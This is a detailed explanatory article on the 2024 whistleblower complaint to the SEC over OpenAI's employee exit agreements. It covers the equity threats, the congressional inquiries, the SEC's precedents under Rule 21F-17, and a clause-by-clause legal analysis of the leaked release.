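# The 2024 whistleblower complaint to the SEC over OpenAI's employee agreements

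## OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC rule against silencing whistleblowers

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The SEC is the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Nobody has published the complaint or its exhibits. The public has only a follow-up letter dated 1 July, which came out on 13 July through Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

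The complaint about OpenAI's contracts went to the SEC, an agency that protects investors, because the SEC has a rule against silencing people who want to talk to its staff. The contracts had become news a few weeks earlier.

### The exit papers

OpenAI was then a private company valued at about $80 billion, and its staff received much of their pay as equity, a share in the company. Such equity vests, meaning employees earn it in stages on a schedule set in their contracts. Employees generally regard vested equity as their own.

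On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that people who left OpenAI could lose all of their vested equity if they refused to sign the company's exit documents, or signed and later broke the terms. Piper had seen the documents, which included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and a nondisparagement clause. The clause barred signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even if the criticism revealed nothing secret. Under the NDA, they could not even admit that the agreement existed.

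The secrecy helps explain why outsiders had noticed so little. They could not tell whether former employees who kept quiet had signed an agreement or had no criticism to make.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, did not sign the exit agreement. He resigned in 2024 after, in his words, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about the same figure. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised on joining, but he avoided taking on further obligations when he left. Piper's first report described the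 money as surrendered. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign, so it is safer to say that Kokotajlo risked the money than that he lost it.

On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, this time with the documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their vested "units", as OpenAI called its equity. In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up legal claims against the company. OpenAI's release also contained the confidentiality and nondisparagement terms, and in exchange the employee got equity that he or she had already earned.

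In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

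One former employee sought legal advice and declined to sign the first agreement. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, saying that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so their owners usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets staff and former staff sell. OpenAI's incorporation documents gave it absolute discretion over who could take part. Equity that its owner cannot sell is of little practical use while the company stays private. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never cancelled anybody's equity and still require former employees to sign before they could sell. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don’t expect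 that to change", but stopped short of a commitment.

### The apology and the release emails

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, between the two reports. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before.

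The documents are hard to reconcile with Altman's account. On 10 April 2023 he had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. These contained the 60-day condition and a power to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone the company dismissed. Kwon signed the separation letter, which stated the same condition in plain language. A signature does not prove that the signer read every page, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

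Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was blunter. In a declaration filed in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and reported by Fortune (2025), he stated that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was in it. The signed documents are stronger evidence than this statement, which is one man's judgement, made while he worked for OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

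In a message to former staff on 23 May, which appears in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also said that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

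The emails differed in wording. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, invited former staff to state publicly that they were free of non-disparagement obligations, and several compared their emails in the comments. One quoted an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the whole agreement but expresses only an intention, which OpenAI could change. Another, who had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and had received no equity, was told that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (A non-solicitation provision typically bars a person from poaching staff or clients.) This is an actual release, but only from those two provisions. The recipient noticed that the duty not to mention the agreement seemed to remain, and asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything in public.

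A third former employee questioned whether an email from OpenAI alone could change the original agreement, which allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. A court might well hold OpenAI to its word anyway, since the law often stops a party from going back on a promise that someone else has relied on. Still, a person deciding whether to criticise a company worth $80 billion would rather not have to test this in court.

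The *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* post estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" that the release was wide. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. She said that people who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email, but could reliably get released if they asked in writing. Piper's evidence is better because she was privately in touch with many former employees, and people newly free to speak may have reasons not to announce it.

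### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven, including Kokotajlo, worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of those eleven withheld their names. The other two came from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

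The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by touching vested benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected;
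- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, which would in effect have to tolerate a breach of confidence. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that these were principles, not laws, and that any implementation would have to work out the details.

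Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the public allegations around the letter thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press concerned a version of GPT-4 that some employees believed Microsoft had released in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that the signatories may have said so little because their agreements forbade them to say more.

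The letter's most important passage for the SEC complaint is about whistleblower law. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher may think a system is dangerous without being able to name a law its maker has broken.

### Rule 21F-17 and the award programme

The SEC rule stems from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis. The act added a section on whistleblowers, Section 21F, to the Securities Exchange Act. To encourage people to report possible violations of the securities laws, the section offered them money, protection from retaliation by their employers, and confidentiality. The SEC (2011) adopted the rules under it, numbered 21F-1 to 21F-17, which took effect on 12 August 2011.

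The last of these, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, is the one at issue. Its paragraph (a), as printed in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation", including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce ...". It makes an exception for certain agreements about information from a lawyer's representation of a client.

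The word "possible" means that the individual does not have to be right about the violation. "Any action" covers more than a lawsuit or the threat of one, and the SEC has treated the use of restrictive wording alone as enough to violate the rule. Bishop remarks in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. He was writing after the SEC had used it against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients, who were not employees.

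Section 21F entitles a person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information to a whistleblower award if the information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects. These awards matter to the rule because a contract can discourage an employee from reporting, without forbidding it, by making the employee give up any award in advance.

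### KBR and Monolith

The SEC first enforced the rule against restrictive contract wording in April 2015, in a case against KBR, an engineering company in Houston. When KBR looked into complaints of misconduct, its investigators had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the witnesses agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and could be disciplined or fired if they did. The statement did not mention the SEC, but a witness who took it literally would have had to ask the company's lawyers for permission before reporting the company.

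The SEC knew of no attempt by KBR to enforce the statement, and of no employee whom it had kept from coming forward. KBR emphasized this, and its chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said the company had never stopped anyone. The SEC still considered the statement a violation because the wording itself was an impediment. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) says that a blanket ban of this kind has "a potential chilling effect". This seems right as a matter of evidence as well as of law, because someone silenced by a contract will rarely go to the SEC to say so.

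KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to contact employees in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011. It also added a savings clause, which states that a contract does not restrict certain legal rights. The clause began, "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me from reporting possible violations", and covered reports to any government agency. Employees did not need the Law Department's permission to make a report and did not have to tell the company that they had made one.

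KBR's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, while OpenAI's were not publicly traded. The rule appears to cover private companies too, since their investors also buy securities. The SEC (2023) charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, over separation agreements it had used from February 2020 to March 2023. An SEC director said at the time that "both private and public companies" must comply.

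Monolith's agreements let departing employees take part in government investigations but made them give up any money an agency might award, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. This term, called an award waiver, did not forbid anyone to report. At least 22 people had left on these terms. Monolith paid $225,000, although the SEC again knew of nobody who had kept quiet as a result.

Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the KBR order states that its findings bind no one else. The two cases are therefore good evidence of how the SEC reads its own rule, but weaker evidence of how a court would read it. Both penalties were small, and neither alone would have reached the threshold for a whistleblower award.

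### Criticism in public and reports to a regulator

Suppose a former OpenAI researcher believes the company rushed a safety test. Whether she is free to publish an article about it depends mainly on the contracts she has signed and which of their terms a court would enforce. The First Amendment does not restrain private employers, and Rule 21F-17(a) covers only communication with SEC staff. If she instead writes to the SEC that OpenAI misled its investors about the test, the rule applies, and OpenAI may not use her contract to stop the letter, even if the same contract could lawfully have stopped the article.

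A company can therefore hold former staff to a promise of public silence without breaking the rule, as long as they remain free to go to the SEC. Giving up all its nondisparagement clauses would not guarantee compliance, because its confidentiality terms could still break the rule. One of the former employees who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* thought the confidentiality terms were the greater obstacle, because most of what an insider could usefully criticise is confidential, and the nondisparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism draws on public information. OpenAI's May 2024 statement addressed vested equity and nondisparagement but gave no assurance about reporting to regulators.

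## What the whistleblowers alleged, and how OpenAI and the government responded

The SEC received the complaint in June 2024, after OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their nondisparagement clauses. Stephen Kohn, of the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), represented the anonymous client or clients. On 1 July he followed up with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, with a copy to Congress. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had objected to restrictive NDAs for over a decade, and published its story on 13 July.

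Nobody has disclosed how many whistleblowers there are. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Kohn wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, described them as "one or more employees or former employees", which also leaves unclear whether they had left the company. The Post interviewed "one of the whistleblowers" and wrote of complaints in the plural. This suggests more than one person, but the Post's wording is weak evidence of a number that Kohn deliberately kept vague.

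The complaint seems to cover more than the contracts. Kohn said in his statement that it also asked the SEC to investigate "the underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". He did not say what these issues were, and the word "may" leaves open the possibility that there were none.

### The four alleged violations

In the letter, Kohn listed four violations, all concerning contract wording. His firm, KKC, repeated them in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

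He alleged that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Reporting that a company has misled its investors plainly disparages it, so an employee who did so would have broken such a clause, read literally. Under OpenAI's exit papers, anyone who committed a breach risked losing vested equity.

Kohn also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. This allegation is the closest to the KBR case and, if true, probably the most damaging, because an employee who asks for permission to report her employer identifies herself as a whistleblower.

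The third allegation was that OpenAI made staff keep their agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations. If so, the contract was both the violation and the main evidence of it, and employees had promised not to show it to anyone. Kohn cited a case in which a unit of JPMorgan Chase had paid $18 million earlier that year over confidentiality agreements with its clients.

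Last, Kohn alleged that OpenAI made its staff sign an award waiver, the kind of term over which the SEC had charged Monolith.

A fifth allegation appears in press reports but not in KKC's list. Nicodemus wrote in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the agreements required staff to notify the company of their communications with regulators. The SEC had objected to a similar term at the video game maker Activision Blizzard, which agreed in 2023 to pay $35 million to settle with the agency. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws, without recognising their right to give trade secrets to the government.

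Some summaries of the letter made stronger claims than its four-item list. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that the agreements "prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC". The list describes missing exemptions, a consent requirement, secrecy and a waiver, which can discourage a report without banning it outright. The Post's opening sentence described OpenAI as illegally stopping staff from warning regulators about grave risks to humanity, but none of the four items mentions AI risk.

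Kohn also linked the complaint to AI safety through President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which told federal agencies to address the dangers of AI, partly by enforcing existing law. Kohn argued that employees are best placed to detect those dangers, so the SEC should make sure they could speak to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the legal claim, because Rule 21F-17(a) never depended on the order, but it removed one reason for the SEC to treat AI companies' contracts as urgent.

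Kohn thought the agreements might also break other laws, including the federal law on obstruction of justice. The provision he cited in the letter punishes retaliation against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. None of the four listed violations is an act of retaliation, so this claim looks weaker than the one under the SEC rule. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports that a KKC fact sheet also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law.

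Without the exhibits, outsiders cannot match each allegation to the clause it is based on. They also could not tell whether the clauses still applied. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that Kohn sometimes called them "prior NDAs".

### Repair or penalty

Kohn urged the SEC to open an investigation immediately. He also asked it to make OpenAI:

- hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained nondisclosure terms;
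- tell all past and current employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
- pay a fine for "each improper agreement";
- cure the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

OpenAI had already changed some of its terms by then, but Kohn wrote that "enforcement action is critical" even if the company was making reforms. He said the purpose was to warn the rest of the industry, not to attack OpenAI. He pointed out that KBR had been penalized even though it had agreed to fix the problem.

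The argument combines two problems that need different remedies. A researcher who left in 2021 and still believes she isn't allowed to talk to the SEC needs to be notified by letter that she is. A fine paid to the Treasury would help her only if she happened to read about it. The case for a fine is its effect on other companies. If a company can use unlawful wording for years and drop it without a penalty once a journalist obtains the documents, its lawyers have little reason to check their templates earlier.

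A company that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to correct its contracts before the SEC asks. The SEC can address this by giving smaller fines to companies that act first, without having to waive the penalty altogether.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", meaning reports that employers cannot legally punish people for making. She added that OpenAI had already changed its departure process "to remove nondisparagement terms".

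In August a second spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said more specifically that the policy protected staff who raised issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to a Post story carried by the Press Herald. She said OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions "for all current and former employees back in May" and had since updated its documents. Altman wrote on X that the company had also voided the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity, a power he said it had never used.

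OpenAI has a respectable defence. It dropped most of its nondisparagement clauses before the whistleblowers went to the SEC, so a government investigation cannot have prompted the change. No former employee has said publicly that OpenAI punished them for contacting the SEC. And a company with valuable secrets has good reason to require its staff to keep them confidential.

The defence covers only part of the complaint. None of these statements mentions award waivers, and OpenAI neither admitted nor denied that its older contracts had required consent before staff spoke to the government. The fact that OpenAI never used its powers would not help it much under the SEC's reading of the rule, since KBR had not enforced its confidentiality statement either.

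### Questions from Congress

Five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Most of the twelve questions in the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), were about safety and security. In two about the exit agreements, the senators asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement clauses, and whether it would remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers.

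Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators on 31 July. He promised not to enforce the nondisparagement agreements unless they were mutual, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. "All current and former employees" was therefore too broad a description of whom the promise covered. On tender offers, he repeated only that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He did not answer the senators' question about selling it.

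The next day, Grassley (2024) sent Altman three questions, due on 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and if so, could he see the new versions?
- How many employees had asked OpenAI since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and what had it answered?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome?

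The second question was useful because even one request would have shown that at least one employee thought permission was necessary. An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret, since employees who feared the company would not have asked for permission. A full answer to the third question would have shown whether the SEC had opened an investigation by that August.

Grassley's staff had already spoken with OpenAI staff on 19 and 29 July and asked for the company's past and current agreements. When he sent the letter, his spokesperson said OpenAI had not provided them. No reply to the three questions has become public, and Grassley, then in the Senate minority, had little power to compel one. He later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited his letter to Altman as background.

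Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote on 8 August and asked for a reply by 22 August. Kwon had told the five senators that OpenAI's employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's agreements.

OpenAI's defence is weak on this point because a company can usually rewrite its handbook alone, whereas a contract generally binds both sides until they change it or one side gives up its rights. Someone who left years ago may never have seen the new handbook but is still bound by whatever she signed. Warren and Trahan also requested every version of the handbook since January 2022, which would have shown whether OpenAI's assurance about government agencies predated the bad press. If OpenAI replied, its reply has not become public.

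### The Raising Concerns Policy

In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. In the published version, OpenAI (2024) stated that it "does not prohibit anyone from electing to report concerns" to the SEC or other agencies. It also promised not to tolerate retaliation, even if a concern raised in good faith proved unfounded.

A longer version followed on 12 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance". For current staff, this contradicts the consent and notification requirements that the whistleblowers had alleged. The new version also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. The 2024 policy's examples of such concerns were violations of law, regulation or company policy, but the definition now includes any good-faith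 concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm.

The policy does less for former employees. It applies to people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. On the web page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". That exception helps former employees, but a notice on a website protects them less securely than a signed amendment to their contracts. Neither the 2024 policy nor the section on outside reporting in its successor mentions waivers of whistleblower awards, which matter most to someone deciding whether a report is worth the risk.

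AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive of its kind at any leading AI company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and it judged that the revision fully or partly met 8 of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI's main remaining doubt was whether employees could enforce the policy's promises in court, since an internal policy ordinarily creates legal rights only if the company says it does.

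The policy also mentions the Integrity Line, a channel for anonymous reports that OpenAI set up in March or April 2024 (it has given both dates). The line may be useful, but its reports go to OpenAI, so it has no bearing on whether the company's contracts discouraged anyone from writing to the SEC.

### The SEC since 2024

Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. He did not describe the response, which could have been anything from an acknowledgement to a request for an interview. An SEC spokesperson would not tell Law360 whether the agency had received a complaint. As of early December 2026, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over its employee agreements.

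Most SEC investigations stay out of public view, so an inquiry into the complaint could have ended quietly, could still be open, or may never have begun. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency filed 456 enforcement actions and closed another 1,095 matters that it had investigated but did not name (SEC, 2026). A company whose shares trade on an exchange will often tell its shareholders about an SEC investigation in its public filings, but OpenAI, as a private company, had no such filings to make.

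The SEC was bringing many cases of this kind when it received the complaint. In September 2024 it charged seven listed companies under Rule 21F-17(a) for requiring employees to waive whistleblower awards. The penalties listed in Stocktwits' *Acadia, AppFolio, AKA Brands Among 7 Publicly Listed Firms Charged By SEC* range from $19,500 to $1.386 million and total about $3 million.

The SEC changed its enforcement priorities after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, has said he wants to concentrate on fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, and the agency has accused its former leadership of pursuing "media headlines". It filed 348 enforcement actions in total in fiscal 2026, about a quarter fewer than the year before (SEC, 2026). A dispute over contract wording, in which no investor is known to have lost money, seems unlikely to be a priority.

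In May 2026 the SEC brought one anyway, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, which paid $148,000. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees signed separation agreements between July 2020 and June 2024 that expressly allowed them to take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC was not aware of anyone who had stayed silent as a result, or of any attempt to enforce the waiver. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted the company, but overlooked some templates until June.

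Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes this as the first settlement of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Atkins. *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, goes further, arguing that the SEC was taking fewer cases and paying fewer awards but "hardening" around rules such as this one. One case in sixteen months is weak evidence of hardening, but it does show that the SEC's view of award waivers outlasted the change of leadership.

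The Foot Locker case also supports Kohn's position on repair, since the company had started to correct its contracts unprompted and still had to pay. But the SEC is not consistent on this. Its figures for fiscal 2025 leave out "several matters where market participants remediated their practices", so some companies evidently avoided a case after correcting their practices, and OpenAI could be one of them.

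The delay so far does not rule out a penalty. The SEC acted against Foot Locker almost two years after the last waiver. Federal law generally allows five years to seek a civil penalty, so the deadline for exit papers used in May 2024 would be May 2029.

Any fine would probably be small. Debevoise calculated that Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement and that Monolith, with at least 22 signatories, paid up to about $10,000 per agreement. If some 500 people signed OpenAI's terms, as the online post that tracked releases from nondisparagement estimated, the penalty at those rates would be between $500,000 and $5 million. At the lower end, the whistleblowers would receive no award, because the penalty would fall below the $1 million threshold.

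## Whether the agreements broke the SEC rule

The complaint's exhibits are not public, so outsiders can check the allegations only against leaked contracts. The most useful of these is the general release that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee and that Vox later published. The whistleblowers may have sent the SEC other documents or older versions of this one.

Paragraph 12 of the release also incorporates, as "Exhibit A", the Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement that employees signed on joining OpenAI. The published file does not include this agreement. It could help OpenAI if it contains an exception for reports to the government, or hurt it if its terms are stricter than the release's. Nothing in the release matches Kohn's claim that OpenAI threatened staff with criminal prosecution, so the claim presumably rests on this agreement or another unpublished document.

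### The permission to talk to agencies

OpenAI's main defence is a sentence in paragraph 5. It provides that "Nothing herein shall preclude Employee from" filing charges, giving information or taking part in investigations before any state or federal agency. The two agencies it names as examples are the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles discrimination at work, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects employees' right to organise. If "herein" means the whole release, the sentence is a savings clause, so nothing else in the document can stop a former employee from writing to the SEC.

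The wording of the release mostly favours OpenAI on this point. "Herein" must mean the whole document both in the opening lines, which refer to promises "herein contained", and in the arbitration clause, which refers to "the matters herein released". But in paragraph 10 the drafters wrote "this section or this Agreement" when they wanted to be sure of covering everything. The grammar of paragraph 5 is also poor. Read literally, it lets the employee give information to a "claim, hearing or investigation", and whistleblowers usually send a tip before there is one. Still, an arbitrator would probably accept OpenAI's reading.

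The SEC considers how a contract affects the person who signed it. *Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement* (Aderton, Littman and Rubin, 2024) describes a case against the broker-dealer Nationwide Planning Associates, whose contracts let clients answer unsolicited questions from government agencies. The SEC objected that the contracts still "created the reasonable impression" that clients could not approach the SEC themselves. A former OpenAI employee had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed, and might well have decided what it allowed without consulting a lawyer.

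Paragraph 6 could have added to the confusion. It lists the legal claims the employee gives up, including claims for retaliation and for "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". In paragraph 5, she promises not to file a complaint in connection with any claim she has released. Someone reading both paragraphs could easily conclude that she has promised not to blow the whistle.

A lawyer would tell her that she is still free to make a report. In paragraph 6 she gives up the right to sue over something OpenAI has already done to her, such as firing her for making a report. The waiver also excludes any claim "which by law cannot be waived", though that helps only a reader who knows which claims those are. None of Kohn's four allegations is about this paragraph, and it would make a weak case on its own.

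### Consent to disclose confidential information

Paragraph 12 is much more of a problem for OpenAI. It forbids the employee to disclose proprietary information, or anything connected with it, without the chief operating officer's prior written consent. Proprietary information includes strategies, policies, staffing and contract provisions. The paragraph has no exception for government agencies. Read on its own, it would require a researcher to get that consent before showing the SEC an internal safety policy that showed OpenAI had misled its investors.

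This is almost exactly what Kohn alleged, and it resembles the KBR statement, which required permission from the company's lawyers. The security company Brink's used a similar term. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), new employees in the United States needed written authorisation from an executive officer before giving confidential information to any third party. From April 2015, an employee who broke the agreement owed $75,000 plus the company's legal fees. The SEC objected that employees had to identify themselves to Brink's as whistleblowers or risk having to pay. Brink's settled for $400,000.

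Under paragraph 11 of OpenAI's release, an employee who broke the confidentiality or nondisparagement terms could lose her equity and owe damages and legal fees. If she held $2 million of equity and thought there was a 5 percent chance of losing it, her expected loss from that alone would be $100,000, more than the fixed sum at Brink's.

OpenAI can reply that paragraph 11 applies only if the company proves a breach, and that a report permitted by paragraph 5 is not a breach. Brink's standard agreement had no comparable permission for most of the period. Brink's conduct was also worse than anything in OpenAI's public record. Its lawyers had received a memo about the KBR case with sample wording for an exception, and a week later the company added the $75,000 term instead of the exception.

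The case of BlueLinx, a distributor of building products in Atlanta, is a better answer to OpenAI. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), the company revised its severance agreements in 2013 to provide that "nothing in this Agreement prevents Employee from filing a charge" with the SEC. The same agreements required employees to notify the legal department before making any legally required disclosure of confidential information. The SEC found that this requirement violated the rule, despite the permission to file a charge, because BlueLinx had not expressly exempted the SEC from the restriction.

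The BlueLinx case is not an exact match for OpenAI's. BlueLinx allowed its employees only to file a charge, and only if the law required the company to allow it. OpenAI also allowed its employees to give information, which is what whistleblowers mostly do.

OpenAI's savings clause has another weakness. Paragraph 12 provides that the confidentiality obligations in the employee's earlier agreements "remain in full force and effect and are unaffected by this Agreement". If so, the permission in paragraph 5 does not affect those obligations, and the employee would need to find an exception in the earlier agreement itself.

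If that agreement has no such exception, it could be a violation by itself. The investment adviser D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly over employment agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information and made no exception for SEC whistleblowers, according to Katz Banks' *SEC Enforcement Action for Rule 21F-17(a) Violations*. If OpenAI's agreement does have a clear exception, the allegation about consent is much weaker. The agreement would do more to settle the question than any other unpublished document.

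### Nondisparagement and notice to HR

In paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to "any third party", which would include the SEC. None of the paragraph's exceptions mentions the agency. The employee keeps her "protected rights", such as the right to act together with colleagues under labour law, "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement". She may also comply with a law or a government order, but only as far as it requires, so this exception does not cover a voluntary tip.

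OpenAI would say that talking to the SEC is a protected right, because Rule 21F-17(a) forbids companies from impeding it. It could add that the clause covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and that a confidential tip is not publicity. These are good legal arguments, but the first depends on the employee already knowing about the SEC rule. Aderton and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, think that a general permission to follow the law is unlikely to satisfy SEC staff.

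Kohn cited the Brink's order in support of this allegation, but the paragraphs he cited are about confidential information, not disparagement. A closer precedent is the SEC's 2016 case against NeuStar. As Aderton and colleagues describe it, NeuStar's severance agreements limited any communication with the SEC that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. OpenAI's clause covers the SEC only through the words "any third party", and paragraph 5 weighs against that reading, so OpenAI's position is better than NeuStar's was.

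Paragraph 14 also requires the employee to give HR prompt written notice of any government order. This may be where the press got the allegation that staff had to tell OpenAI about their contacts with regulators. If so, the allegation overstates the term. An employee who received an SEC subpoena would have to tell the company, but one who volunteered information would not, because they had received no order.

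The SEC has objected to notice terms before. AppFolio, one of the seven companies it charged in September 2024, had 68 consulting agreements that prohibited contractors from volunteering information to government agencies. If an agency ordered a contractor to disclose something, the contractor had to tell AppFolio within two business days, and early enough for the company to contest the order. OpenAI's term is milder because the employee did not have to delay her answer while the company considered a challenge. But *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (Lin, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the SEC also acted in 2023 over clauses that made former employees notify the company of agency requests, so the milder version carries some risk too.

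### Secrecy of the agreement's terms

Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", though she may show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. It also makes exceptions for disclosures that the law requires and, again, for rights that nobody can waive by agreement. It does not clearly allow her to send the SEC a copy of the release, even if she thinks the release itself broke the SEC rule.

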